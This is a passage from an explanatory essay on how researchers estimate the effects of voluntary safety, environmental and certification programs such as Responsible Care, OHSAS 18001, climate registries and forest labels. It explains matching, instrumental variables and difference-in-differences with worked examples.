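| Large plants | 80 | 3 | 20 | 4 |
| Small plants | 20 | 0.5 | 80 | 1 |

Members average 2.5 accidents and non-members 1.6, so the code appears to add 0.9, but only because most members are large plants, which have more accidents. Matching corrects for this by giving each member plant the accident rate of non-members of the same size, which is 4 for large plants and 1 for small ones. On that basis, the 80 large and 20 small members would have averaged (80 × 4 + 20 × 1) ÷ 100 = 3.4 accidents without the code, so the code removed 0.9.

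This works only if members and non-members with the same score would have had the same harm without the program. In terms of potential outcomes, with e(X) as the score:

$$E[Y(0)\mid D=1,\,e(X)]=E[Y(0)\mid D=0,\,e(X)]$$

The left-hand side is the accident rate that members would have had without the code, which nobody can observe, so no amount of data can confirm the equation. Suppose the large members run older reactors than the large non-members, and no database records reactor age. Without the code, the large members would have had 5 accidents per 100 plants, rather than 4. The code then prevents 2 accidents per 100 large plants, but the matching estimate is only 1. Or suppose the large members' managers had always cared more about safety, and their plants would have had 3 accidents per 100 even without the code. The code then has no effect at large plants, but the matching estimate is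 still 1. Statisticians call this problem hidden confounding.

Matching also needs enough non-members to compare with. In the example, 80 large members are compared with only 20 large non-members, so a bad year at one of the 20 would shift the result a lot. The real data had a similar imbalance. In the pollution working paper, members' plants averaged 264 employees and other plants averaged 102.

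The instrumental-variable estimate is 4.5 times the matching estimate. Both are meant to measure the effect on joiners, using the same plants and accidents, so they should differ only by chance if both sets of assumptions hold. Hidden hazards like the old reactor would explain why matching gives the smaller number, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran find weak signs of them in their model. A bad instrument would also explain the gap. Chance might too, because their estimate of the average effect across all plants is imprecise, at 1.8 fewer accidents per 100, with a standard error of 1.1 and a 95 percent interval from 4.0 fewer to 0.4 more.

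A government that saw only the instrumental-variable estimate would expect a code like this to prevent about two in three serious accidents. If it saw only the matching estimate, it would expect the code to prevent fewer than one in three, because members had 1.59 accidents and would have had an estimated 0.66 more without the code. The researchers deserve credit for reporting both. They estimate yearly savings of $180 million to $800 million, and most of that range comes from the choice of method.

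### Auditors arrive in 2005

The association eventually accepted that its members needed outside auditors, and Responsible Care, which had been close to a pledge for 15 years, became a certification scheme. The association announced the change in 2002 and made certification compulsory from 2005. Independent auditing firms would visit each company's headquarters and plants, and each company would have to renew its certificate every three years.

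The later audit requirement is a better test than a company's decision to join, because firms choose when to join and may do so when a new chief executive is also changing other things. Companies that joined in 1990 could not have been attracted by the audits, because there weren't any. When the association later imposed audits on them, researchers could compare each plant before and after, which removes the influence of any hidden trait that stays constant, such as an old reactor. The change at non-members estimates what would have happened anyway, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

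Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, made this comparison for the emissions of 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect.

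The margin of error matters here, as it did in the 33/50 studies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's (2017) appendix to the accident study includes estimates from a larger sample of 20,281 plant-years. In that sample, certification was associated with 0.09 more accidents per 100 plants a year, with a 95 percent interval from 0.46 fewer to 0.64 more. The interval rules out a reduction anywhere near 2.99 but not one of 0.46, which would be more than a quarter of members' accident rate in the 1990s. Adding instruments to guard against self-selection increased the standard error about fortyfold, which made the estimate useless.

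The rule change is an imperfect test because members had three years' notice, which gave them time to resign if they wanted to avoid audits or to prepare if they meant to pass. Any improvements they made before 2005 would count toward the baseline and hide some of the effect. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), a draft of the emissions study, the first audits were not due until the end of 2007. The draft still treats every member as certified from 2005, which dilutes the effect further. The researchers did construct their data to limit the problem of plants that entered or left the program around the change.

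Auditors may also have had little left to improve. The same draft cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the activities in the original code by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988, so non-members had to do most of them too. The certificate, like ISO 14001, set no limit on emissions.

### Is there a split to explain?

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran believe that the code reduced accidents but not pollution, and they have a sensible explanation. An explosion is expensive for the company that has it. They use a figure of $26 million per accident for property damage alone, before lawsuits or higher insurance premiums. Prevention can be fairly cheap, because much of it depends on managers being attentive, and workers have good reason to cooperate. But cutting toxic releases usually takes new equipment, and a company may gain nothing from releasing less of a chemical that the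 law doesn't restrict.

The code was also well suited to getting managers' attention. Chief executives signed the annual reports, and those from leading firms pressed laggards at quarterly regional meetings. They had a selfish reason to do so, because an accident at one company could hurt the others. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this harm increased after a major industry crisis and decreased once the industry had set up its self-regulatory program.

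Differences in measurement could also produce a split. King and Lenox worried that members might report their toxic releases more carefully than other companies did, and so look dirtier than they were. Deaths and hospital stays are much harder to overlook, but they are so rare that a few dozen accidents can change the result. The choice of toxicity weights also matters. The weights King and Lenox used had a correlation of only 0.43 with a set that EPA was developing.

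Whether an accident counts as related to the code depends partly on whether investigators cited a violation. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned workplace-safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. If investigators were also more lenient with members after an accident, fewer of the members' accidents would count as related to the code. That might partly explain why the estimated fall was larger for code-related accidents, at 85.9 percent, than for accidents overall.

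The instrument is a more serious worry, because strict pollution rules can affect safety directly. *Dying to Survive* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that China's tougher environmental law of 2014 raised industrial accidents in heavily polluting industries by about 60 percent, probably because companies short of money cut their spending on safety. If American rules on hazardous air pollutants had the same effect, firms with a high share of these pollutants would have had more accidents for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care. The true benefit of the code would then be even larger than 2.99, which is even harder to believe. The error could also run the other way, because a company that replaces leaking valves to comply with pollution rules may prevent some fires as well, and the estimate would have wrongly included those in the code's benefit.

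Later data give another reason for doubt. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years from 1995 to 2004, before certification, and estimated that membership increased accidents, though the effect was not significant. For 2005 to 2010, they estimated a decrease, significant at the 10 percent level. In their 2014 draft, they suggest that the code worked only in its early years, or that other companies caught up. But the instrument's relationship to membership had also reversed. The original study used the share of hazardous air pollutants as an instrument because firms with a high share were more likely to be members, whereas in the data for 1995 to 2004 those firms were less likely to be members.

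The explanation about incentives may well be right, but the evidence for the drop in accidents it is meant to explain comes from one data set and two estimates that differ by a factor of more than four. The studies of the 2005 rule change used the same design to examine emissions and accidents in the same industry over the same years, and found no clear effect on either. They measure the effect of adding auditors to the code, so they can't show what the code did before 2005. They do suggest that some of the original disagreement came from using a different instrument for each outcome.

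## Workplace-safety, quality and environmental certificates: following the same sites over time

Responsible Care was limited to one industry, but firms in any industry can seek certification to ISO 9001 for the quality of their products or ISO 14001 for the environment. For health and safety at work, they could seek certification to OHSAS 18001, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in 1999. OSHwiki dates its official withdrawal to 2021, after firms had three years to move to its successor, ISO 45001. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI.

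All three certificates are based on management-system standards, which require a firm to have procedures for finding problems, assigning responsibility, training staff and correcting mistakes. The auditor checks that these procedures exist and that staff follow them. A standard for outcomes would instead set a limit, such as 3 injuries a year per 100 workers. Martin Cottam, the chair of the ISO committee on workplace safety, explained in LRQA's *The Future in Focus* (2022) that the safety certificate requires no particular level of safety. Similarly, Potoski and Prakash note in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* that a firm certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, must commit to obeying environmental law better but doesn't have to show that it has done so.

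It makes sense to audit procedures because an auditor would learn little from injuries alone at a small site. A warehouse with 50 workers can go years without a serious injury through luck. But someone still has to test whether the procedures prevent injuries, and for a long time hardly anyone had. The Institute for Work & Health's systematic review *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management systems*, completed in 2005, concluded that the published evidence was insufficient.

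### Safer before certification, and safer still afterwards

The American study by Viswanathan and colleagues is unusually useful because it estimates the selection effect and the treatment effect separately. It combines certifiers' records for 1995 to 2016 with injury data that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects from individual workplaces. Ten certifiers supplied the name, address and date for just over 1,300 OHSAS 18001 certificates, according to Cottam's description of an earlier version of the study. The bureau surveys nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and the law requires private employers to respond, so the data cover both certified and uncertified sites.

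The analysis of injuries before and after certification used far fewer sites, roughly 300 according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. The bureau surveys a sample of sites each year, so many of the certified sites were probably not surveyed both before and after they joined.

Safer sites were more likely to join. In the earlier version, each additional injury or illness at a site was associated with 21 percent lower odds of certifying within the next two years, and each case that caused lost working time was associated with 36 percent lower odds. Buyers could therefore take the certificate as a sign of a safer site, even though the standard sets no limit on injuries.

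After certification, the sites had an estimated 20 percent fewer injuries and illnesses than they would have had without it. Cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties fell by 24 percent. Michael Toffel, one of the researchers, told BSI that they paired each certified site with a similar one that never certified, then compared the two over several years before and after the certification date. This combines matching, the method used on Responsible Care, with difference-in-differences.

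### Four numbers and one assumption

Difference-in-differences needs at least two groups and two periods. Suppose these are injuries per 1,000 workers a year:

| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that certified | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| Sites that did not | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| Gap | −10 | −16 | −6 |

Comparing the two groups afterwards gives a gap of 16, but 10 of that existed before anyone had a certificate. Comparing the certified sites with their own past gives a fall of 12, but injuries also fell by 6 at the other sites. Subtracting one change from the other deals with both problems:

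$$(28-40)-(44-50)=-6$$

As in the studies of Responsible Care's 2005 audit rule, any trait of a site that stays the same cancels out. So does anything that affects both groups equally, such as a new law. What remains is the effect on joiners, provided that their injuries would otherwise have changed by the same amount as everyone else's. This is the parallel trends assumption:

$$E[Y_{after}(0)-Y_{before}(0)\mid D=1]=E[Y_{after}(0)-Y_{before}(0)\mid D=0]$$

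Under this assumption, the certified sites in the example would have had 40 − 6 = 34 injuries per 1,000 workers without their certificates. The actual figure of 28 is 18 percent lower.

"The same amount" could also mean the same number of injuries or the same percentage. The uncertified sites' injuries fell by 6, which is 12 percent of 50. If the certified sites would also have improved by 12 percent without certification, they would have ended at 35.2 injuries per 1,000 workers, so certification prevented 7.2, or 20 percent. The two readings give different results because the groups started at different levels. Pairing sites with similar injury rates makes the choice matter less.

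The more serious danger is that something else changes at the same time as certification. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 manufacturers listed on American stock exchanges and found that safety, sales growth, labor productivity and profitability improved after certification. A safety standard could perhaps produce all of these gains, but so could a new management team with money to spend, which might get the company certified at the same time.

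### In Denmark, the gap came first

Danish workplaces showed a similar gap, but it existed before certification. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) linked a national register of certified workplaces to insurance records of accidents from 2010 to 2018. It compared 805 workplaces that certified with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not. Two years before certification, the risk of a severe accident was 14 percent lower at the workplaces that later certified than at the matched workplaces (95 percent interval, 2 to 24 percent lower). Three years after certification, it was 15 percent lower (3 to 25 percent). A buyer could have used the certificate to find a safer workplace, but there was no sign that workplaces became safer after certification.

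Dyreborg and colleagues suggest that the early gap may have arisen because safer workplaces chose to certify, or because workplaces made their improvements while preparing for the audit. In the second case, certification did reduce accidents, but a comparison that starts at the certification date would miss the reduction because it came earlier.

In the invented example, suppose certified sites normally had 40 injuries per 1,000 workers, but preparing for the audit had already cut this to 36 the year before. Economists call such early changes anticipation. A researcher who uses that year as the baseline sees a fall from 36 to 28. Subtracting the general decline of 6 leaves an estimated effect of 2, but the true effect is 6. Using an earlier baseline recovers the missing 4, but the researcher must then assume that the trends would have stayed parallel for longer.

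Many studies of standards can't account well for the period when a firm is preparing for certification, because they record only whether it has adopted the standard. The World Bank's *The effects of adopting internationals standards*, a review of 28 studies, found that most used a yes-or-no variable, which counts the months of preparation as "no".

In Denmark, selection seems the more likely explanation for most of the gap, since two years is a long time to prepare for an audit. The finding of "no further decrease" is also imprecise. If the two Danish estimates were independent, the 95 percent interval for the change between them would range from a fall of about 17 percent to a rise of about 18 percent. The true interval is probably narrower, because dangerous workplaces tend to stay dangerous. A 20 percent fall in severe accidents is therefore unlikely, but a fall of 5 or 10 percent remains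 possible.

The American study doesn't clearly contradict this. Its 20 percent figure covers all recorded injuries and illnesses, most of them presumably less serious than the Danish severe accidents, and Cottam described the evidence on the most severe cases as rather imprecise. But the Danish researchers also found no decrease in reportable accidents overall, and this does seem to conflict with the American result.

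### Accidents that never reach the register

Certification may have changed how many accidents Danish workplaces reported. The Danish Working Environment Authority (Arbejdstilsynet) examined this in a 2016 note to parliament, *Forekomst af anmeldte arbejdsulykker og erhvervssygdomme på certificerede virksomheder*. Employers reported only about half of the accidents they were legally required to report. Certified workplaces must have procedures for obeying safety law, including the duty to report, so the authority thought it reasonable to assume that they left far fewer accidents unreported, or none.

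Its figures for 2012 to 2014 fit that explanation. Certified workplaces reported more accidents per employee than uncertified ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 7 of 14 industry groups after adjusting for size. For accidents expected to keep someone off work for more than three weeks, which are harder to overlook, it was significant in only 2. The authority also warned that certified workplaces might have had more accidents to begin with.

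Better reporting can hide a fall in accidents. Suppose a workplace has 100 accidents a year and reports 50 of them. Certification reduces the accidents to 80 and raises the share reported from 50 to 62.5 percent. The workplace still reports 50, so a study of reported accidents would find no effect.

The same problem could affect the American study, since employers supply those figures as well. The real reduction was larger than 20 percent if certified sites got better at recording injuries, and smaller if their managers stopped recording minor injuries such as sprained wrists to show the auditor a clean record. Counting only severe injuries would avoid most of this uncertainty but, as with Responsible Care, would leave few cases to count.

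### Joining after a bad year

Spain seems at first to have the opposite kind of selection. Cottam mentioned two Spanish studies in which firms that sought certification had worse accident records at the time than other firms. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a survey of 5,147 Spanish companies and found that certification was most common in construction and metalworking, where minor accidents were also most common. Across 51 industries, the correlation between the share of certified firms and the rate of minor accidents was 0.63.

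Within construction, though, certified firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 186 at uncertified firms. Firms in dangerous industries may be more likely to seek certification, and the safer ones among them more likely to get it. The survey covers a single period, and the certified construction firms were also larger, so it can't show whether certification contributed to the gap. Another reason for caution is that 37 percent of the companies counted as certified, which seems very high for a sample in which more than a quarter had fewer than 10 employees.

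Difference-in-differences can mislead when firms certify because of a bad accident record. In the invented example, joiners might normally have 40 injuries per 1,000 workers but have 46 one year, which alarms their boards into certifying. Even if the certificate does nothing, injuries return to normal and also follow the general decline of 6, ending at 34. The calculation is then (34 − 46) − (44 − 50) = −6, the same as for the certificate that worked.

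Economists call this pattern Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who noticed in the 1970s that people's earnings tended to fall just before they entered job training. As with EPA's list of top polluters, this is regression to the mean, except that here the firms select themselves. Averaging several earlier years reduces the effect of one bad year.

The American sites had good records before they joined. If that was partly luck, their injuries should have drifted back up after certification, which would make the 20 percent estimate too small. But matching can create an error in the other direction. Suppose certified sites truly average 40 injuries, most other sites average 50, and the researcher matches the certified sites with uncertified ones that also recorded 40. Some of these uncertified sites really average 45 and had a lucky year. In those pairs, the uncertified site later returns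 to 45 while the certified site stays at 40, and the researcher wrongly credits the certificate with preventing 5 injuries. The American study could have this problem to the extent that it chose comparison sites by their past injuries, although using several years of data would reduce it.

### When firms join in different years

Firms certify at different times. For years, researchers handled this with two-way fixed effects, a regression with a constant for each firm and each year and a single effect of certification. It works if certification has the same effect at every firm and the full effect appears immediately. But firms take time to learn new procedures, and if the effect grows over time, the regression can give a badly wrong estimate.

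Two hypothetical firms operate in an industry with no general trend in injuries. Certification prevents 2 injuries per 1,000 workers in its first year and 8 in its second.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, certified from year 2 | 40 | 38 | 32 |
| Firm B, certified from year 3 | 40 | 40 | 38 |

Between years 1 and 2, Firm A's injury rate falls by 2 per 1,000 workers while Firm B's stays the same, so the estimated effect is −2, which is correct. Between years 2 and 3, Firm B certifies, and the regression uses Firm A for comparison. Firm B's rate falls by 2, but Firm A's falls by 6 because it is still benefiting from its own certificate. The estimated effect is (−2) − (−6) = +4. The regression averages the two results and gives an estimated effect of 1 additional injury per 1,000 workers, even though certification prevented injuries at both firms.

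Andrew Goodman-Bacon (2021) breaks the regression estimate down into comparisons like these and shows how much weight each one gets. Newer estimators leave out the bad comparisons. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's method (2021) compares the firms that certified in a given year only with firms that had not yet certified or never did, then averages the results. Kirill Borusyak, Xavier Jaravel and Jann Spiess (2024) estimate the firm and year constants using only data from firms that never certified and from the years before other firms did. They then use those constants to predict how many injuries the certified firms would have had without certification, and subtract that prediction from the actual number.

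With the two invented firms, either method would recover the effect of −2 in year 2 but give no estimate for year 3, because by then there is no uncertified firm left to compare with. Real industries have the same problem once nearly every firm is certified. The American study, as Toffel describes it, avoids the faulty comparison by pairing each certified site with an uncertified one.

### How unequal would the trends have to be?

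Researchers usually defend the parallel-trends assumption with an event study, which estimates the gap between the two groups separately for each year before and after certification. The assumption looks plausible if the gap is steady for several years and widens only once sites are certified, but doubtful if the gap was already widening before then.

A steady gap is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because small differences in trend are hard to detect. Suppose joiners were improving 3 percent a year faster than other firms for reasons unrelated to certification. Over two years the difference would be about 6 percent, which a study as precise as the Danish one would probably miss. Over five years it would grow to 14 percent and could be mistaken for a sizable effect of certification. Trends can also be parallel for a decade and then diverge when a new safety director arrives and applies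 for a certificate.

A pandemic can also make injury trends at participating and non-participating firms diverge. Ontario's workplace insurance board launched a voluntary safety-management program shortly before COVID-19. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) followed 1,680 participating firms and matched non-participants for 48 months. It found limited evidence that the program reduced injuries overall. After the researchers excluded COVID-19 claims, participation was associated with 19 percent fewer lost-time injuries in manufacturing (95 percent interval, 4 to 32 percent) and 8 percent fewer at larger firms, but with no apparent reduction in healthcare, in construction or at smaller firms. Excluding those claims doesn't make the trends parallel if the pandemic also changed how much work each group did or how tired its staff were. The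 9 percent reduction at firms that had progressed through the program is even harder to interpret, because firms that continue with a safety program probably differ from those that drop out.

Since nobody can prove that trends would have been parallel, a better approach is to say how far from parallel they would have to be to overturn the result. Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth developed a formal way to do this in 2023. In simplified form, suppose the estimated effect is −6, with a 95 percent interval from −10 to −2. Suppose also that before certification, over a period of the same length, the joiners' trend differed from the other firms' by 1 injury per 1,000 workers. If the trends could differ by that much again, in either direction, the interval widens to between −11 and −1. If they could differ by twice as much, it runs from −12 to 0, and the result is no longer clearly different from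 zero. The researcher can then report that the finding holds as long as the later difference in trends is less than twice the earlier one. (The full method also allows for uncertainty in the earlier difference.)

If certification had no effect, certified American sites must have been improving about 5 percent a year faster than their partners for other reasons to produce the 20 percent estimate. This rough calculation assumes about four years between the "before" and "after" figures. That is a lot for sites chosen because they were similar, but the 14 percent gap in Denmark grew at about that speed if it opened over the three years before the researchers first measured it. Certification probably reduced recorded injuries at these American sites, but the reduction could easily be half the estimated 20 percent. This is a weaker conclusion than that of BSI, which sells these certificates and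 wrote that the American research had "conclusively" proved their value.

### Environmental and quality certificates

Toffel's earlier study of ISO 14001, *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, had also found that better performers joined and then improved. Potoski and Prakash instead found that sites with middling compliance records were the most likely to join. They studied 3,709 American sites subject to air-pollution rules, 151 of which had been certified by the end of 2001, and measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each site spent in violation of those rules. The estimated probability of joining was 1.8 percent for a site that had been in violation about half the time in 1995 and 1996, and about 1 percent for a site that had been in violation all or none of that time.

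They estimated that certification reduced the time in violation by 7.7 percentage points, or about four weeks a year. The simple gap they report was much smaller, at 11.4 percent of the time for certified sites and 12.5 percent for the others. If both results are right, the certified sites would have spent 19.1 percent of the time in violation without their certificates:

$$11.4-12.5=(11.4-19.1)+(19.1-12.5)=-7.7+6.6$$

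On this account, selection concealed most of the benefit. But that selection effect is very large, and it depends on the statistical correction for who joined. The correction used each site's emissions in 1995 and 1996 as an instrument. Potoski and Prakash argue that emissions don't directly affect compliance, because the rules mostly prescribe equipment and record-keeping and seldom limit the total amount a site may emit. Yet a site that emits more may have more equipment to maintain, and more that can break. They report that the result holds without this assumption, but the correction then relies on another, that the unmeasured influences on joining follow a bell curve. The simple gap is also in doubt, because the paper's average for all sites, 11.4 percent, is too low if the uncertified 96 percent averaged 12.5.

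*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), a companion study of more than 3,000 sites, found that certified sites also reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The "weak sword" is the standard's limited monitoring and punishment. Unlike the American injury study, neither study followed sites through the year they certified. The compliance study adjusts for each site's record in 1995 and 1996, but a lot can change at a factory over the next five years.

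ISO 9001 deals with the quality of products and services and has no rules specifically about injuries. Yet in a 2010 study summarized by Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues, Levine and Toffel compared nearly 1,000 matched companies in California and found that injury rates fell slightly among those that adopted the standard. Writing down how a job is done may help managers notice that it is dangerous. Or firms that seek any certificate may already be getting better organized, in which case some of the improvement credited to the safety standard, OHSAS 18001, would have happened without it. Researchers could test this by comparing firms that adopted OHSAS 18001 with similar firms that adopted ISO 9001 in the same year. Both groups would have decided to write procedures and face an auditor, so a difference in their later injuries would be better evidence that the safety rules themselves had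 an effect.

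## Climate pledges, ski resorts and forests: the wider record of voluntary environmental programs

Injury studies depend on the accidents that employers record, and certification can change what they record. Researchers who study environmental programs can sometimes avoid this problem by using data collected for other purposes, such as census data on energy spending, fuel records that power companies must file by law, or satellite images of forests. These data show small effects or no detectable effect for most of the programs below, and members of one program reported cuts while their emissions rose.

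### Two climate programs and the census

From 1993 until about 2000, EPA ran a program for manufacturers called Climate Wise. A firm had to estimate its greenhouse gas emissions, name the actions it would take to cut them and report its progress. In return it got publicity and free advice from energy experts. More than 600 industrial firms signed up. The Energy Department also ran a public registry where organizations could report cuts they had made, known as 1605(b) after the section of the 1992 law that created it. By the 2004 reporting year, 417 had done so, according to the department's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006). The direct reductions they claimed grew from 63 million metric tons for 1994 to 277 million for 2004.

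To find out how much of this the programs had caused, Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007), in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, linked the participants to confidential plant records at the Census Bureau. They matched 377 of the 671 Climate Wise participants, which together had 2,311 plants. They also matched 83 of the 383 organizations on their registry list, which had 1,791 plants. Most of the unmatched registry members were power companies and other organizations outside manufacturing.

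Their measure of harm was each plant's spending on fuel and electricity. The bureau keeps individual answers confidential, so a firm gains no publicity from understating its energy bill. But spending measures emissions only indirectly. A plant that switches from coal to gas can cut its emissions while its fuel bill stays the same, and a chemical plant that stops releasing nitrous oxide may save no energy.

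Morgenstern and colleagues tried two ways of dealing with selection. One was a statistical model that allows for hidden traits that affect both joining and energy use. As instruments, they tried the distance from a plant to the nearest regional EPA office and the local membership rate of a national environmental group, but neither predicted joining well. They sensibly decided not to trust the resulting estimates for Climate Wise, which ran from a 76 percent fall in electricity spending among plants that joined in 1999 to an 82 percent rise among those that joined in 1994.

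The other way was matching. A plant that never joins has no joining date, so it is unclear which years to compare. The researchers therefore estimated, for each year, the probability that a plant still outside the program would join, using its size, growth and energy spending, and in some versions its industry and region. They then paired each joiner with the non-member whose probability that year was closest, and compared how the two plants' spending changed over the next one, two and three years.

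Neither program had a clear effect on fuel spending. Electricity spending fell by 4 to 8 percent among registry members, relative to their partners, and stayed lower for at least three years. Among Climate Wise members it rose by 3 to 5 percent, and the difference disappeared after two years. The researchers concluded that the overall effects were no more than 10 percent and probably less than 5. *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the United States* (Pizer, Morgenstern and Shih, 2010), a later version of the work, kept these estimates.

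The rise is odd for an energy-saving program. Some plants may have replaced fuel-burning equipment with electric equipment, which moves the emissions to a power station. Faster-growing plants were also more likely to join, and the matching may not have fully removed that difference. The researchers matched plants on growth, including growth after the joining date, but matching on later growth is valid only if joining doesn't affect it. The fall among registry members is more plausible, but the registry may not have caused it, because most members also belonged to other government programs.

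### Reporting cuts while emissions rose

The power companies missing from the census study had to file detailed fuel data with a federal regulator, whether or not they used the registry. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared the companies' reports with their actual emissions. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions increased. In an early version of the study, emissions rose in 323 of 550 reports, according to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007).

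Companies could produce this result without lying, because the rules let them report on individual projects and leave out the rest of their business. They could also measure their cuts against any year from 1987 to 1990, the average of those years, or a hypothetical level of emissions. Suppose a utility refurbishes one power station and saves 50,000 tons, then burns more coal elsewhere to meet growing demand and adds 200,000 tons. It could truthfully report only the 50,000-ton cut. A researcher who used the registry to measure harm would record an improvement, even though the utility's emissions had risen by 150,000 tons.

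Kim and Lyon's study does not show that the registry increased pollution, even though non-participants' emissions fell over the same years. Participants tended to be large firms and, according to the University of Michigan's account, faced growing demand, so their emissions would probably have risen anyway. Kim and Lyon found that participating had no significant effect on changes in a company's carbon intensity (its emissions relative to its output). Their study is strong evidence, however, that the reports were misleading.

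Their explanation of who joined also changed. In the 2007 account, participants were more often in states with many members of environmental groups, but the published paper found that pressure from such groups made participation less likely. The explanation that companies hoped a future climate law would give them credit for early reductions was more stable. EPA's *Benefits of Environmental Information Disclosure* (2011), the record of a workshop where Lyon presented the work, lists this among the reasons that bigger emitters took part.

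The Energy Department revised the rules in 2006 and required participants to report for the whole company. In 2025 it proposed to rescind its requirements for reporting, certification and independent verification. Lewis (2025) supported the proposal on behalf of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*.

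### Ski resorts, model factories and Ohio's biggest polluters

The American ski industry's association launched its Sustainable Slopes charter in 2000. A 2004 study by Jorge Rivera and Peter deLeon, described in High Country News' *Ski areas' green image not backed by action*, found that the charter had no outside oversight, specific standards or penalties. Its 177 members were more likely than other resorts to get poor marks on a scorecard compiled by conservation groups. A 2006 follow-up by Rivera, deLeon and Charles Koerber covered the charter's first five years and found no difference in environmental performance between members and non-members. Even so, over 200 ski areas have now signed the charter, according to the association's own *Sustainable Slopes* page.

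The scorecard avoids self-reporting because campaigners graded the resorts. But the campaigners had their own priorities. If they marked resorts down for expanding, and expanding resorts were more likely to join the green charter, members would score badly even if the charter had done no harm.

EPA's Performance Track, which ran from 2000 to 2009, had stricter formal requirements. To join, a factory or other site had to be in substantial compliance with the law and set itself goals that went beyond it. In return, EPA publicly praised members as top environmental performers, reduced some of their paperwork and gave them low priority for routine inspections. Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, examined how EPA screened applicants, studied five matched pairs of member and non-member sites, and surveyed many more. They found little evidence that members outperformed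 similar sites. Members differed mainly in valuing government recognition more and seeking more contact with officials and local groups, so Coglianese and Nash called them "extroverts".

A program that selects outgoing companies will look good on any measure that rewards talking about the environment. Fewer inspections could also make members look better, because inspectors find fewer violations at sites they seldom visit. EPA could not tell whether Performance Track worked. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007) found that the program lacked measures of its results, and that EPA had missed a goal tied to members' commitments. In December 2008, Lisa Jackson called the program "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value." A few months later, as the new head of EPA, she closed it.

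Ohio's Tox-Minus Initiative is more informative about method. In September 2007 the state's environmental agency invited 100 of the top emitters of toxic chemicals, ranked by their 2005 emissions, to set their own five-year targets. Forty-four of them and nine other plants joined. The 56 that refused are useful to researchers because they received the invitation but did not take part in the program.

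Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, compared air emissions before and after 2007, between joiners and matched non-joiners, and between invited and uninvited plants. They concluded that the invitation produced a significant decline in emissions, whether or not a plant joined. But participants cut emissions covered by the federal Clean Air Act significantly more than non-participants did.

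If a letter alone can cut emissions, the 33/50 studies that used invitations as an instrument can't separate the effect of joining from the effect of being invited. But Ohio's letter may not have caused the decline that Griffiths and colleagues report. They measured the decline in absolute amounts, and the invited plants released more to begin with. If every plant in Ohio had cut emissions by 20 percent, one that released a million pounds would have dropped by 200,000 pounds and one that released 100,000 by only 20,000. The years after the program began also included a deep recession, which may have hit the largest plants hardest. Regression to the mean is less of a worry here than in 33/50, because one version of the analysis starts from 2003 instead of the year in which the plants were ranked.

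### Forest labels checked by satellite

Satellite images cover the forests of both members and non-members, and they date back to before most of the land was certified. They also don't depend on what owners report. Two studies from 2018 used these images to test certification in the strict sense, with outside auditors and a certificate that can be withdrawn.

Allen Blackman, Leonard Goff and Marisol Rivera Planter, in *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*, studied the Forest Stewardship Council's label in Mexico. The council certifies forests whose managers follow its environmental and social rules for logging. The researchers matched certified forests with uncertified ones that had similar land, locations and logging permits, then compared how much forest each group lost before and after certification. They could not rule out that certification had no effect on deforestation.

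This finding is narrower than it sounds. Forests already managed for timber may not be the ones that farmers are clearing, so there may have been little deforestation to prevent. The label also covers matters such as the treatment of workers and the choice of which trees to cut, and a satellite that detects cleared land will miss improvements in these.

In *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, Kimberly Carlson and colleagues did find that certification reduced deforestation. They compared plantations certified by the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil with similar uncertified ones, using data on about 188,000 square kilometers of plantations from 2001 to 2015. Certified plantations lost 6.6 percent of their remaining forest a year, rather than the estimated 9.8 percent they would have lost without certification. This 33 percent reduction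 is among the largest in this literature.

Certification saved very little forest, however, because most plantations had hardly any left when they were certified. By 2015, certified plantations held less than 1 percent of the forest remaining on Indonesian oil palm plantations. Cutting the annual loss by 3.2 percentage points on 1 percent of the forest saves about 0.03 percent of the total each year. Certification also had no detectable effect on fires or on the loss of forest growing on peat, which stores a great deal of carbon.

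Owners who had already cleared their land could most easily promise not to clear it. A good comparison group does not remove this kind of selection effect. The 33 percent estimate may be correct for the plantations that joined and still be weak evidence about the heavily forested ones that didn't. It also can't show whether a company with a certified plantation cleared forest on another one instead.

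### What goes with better results

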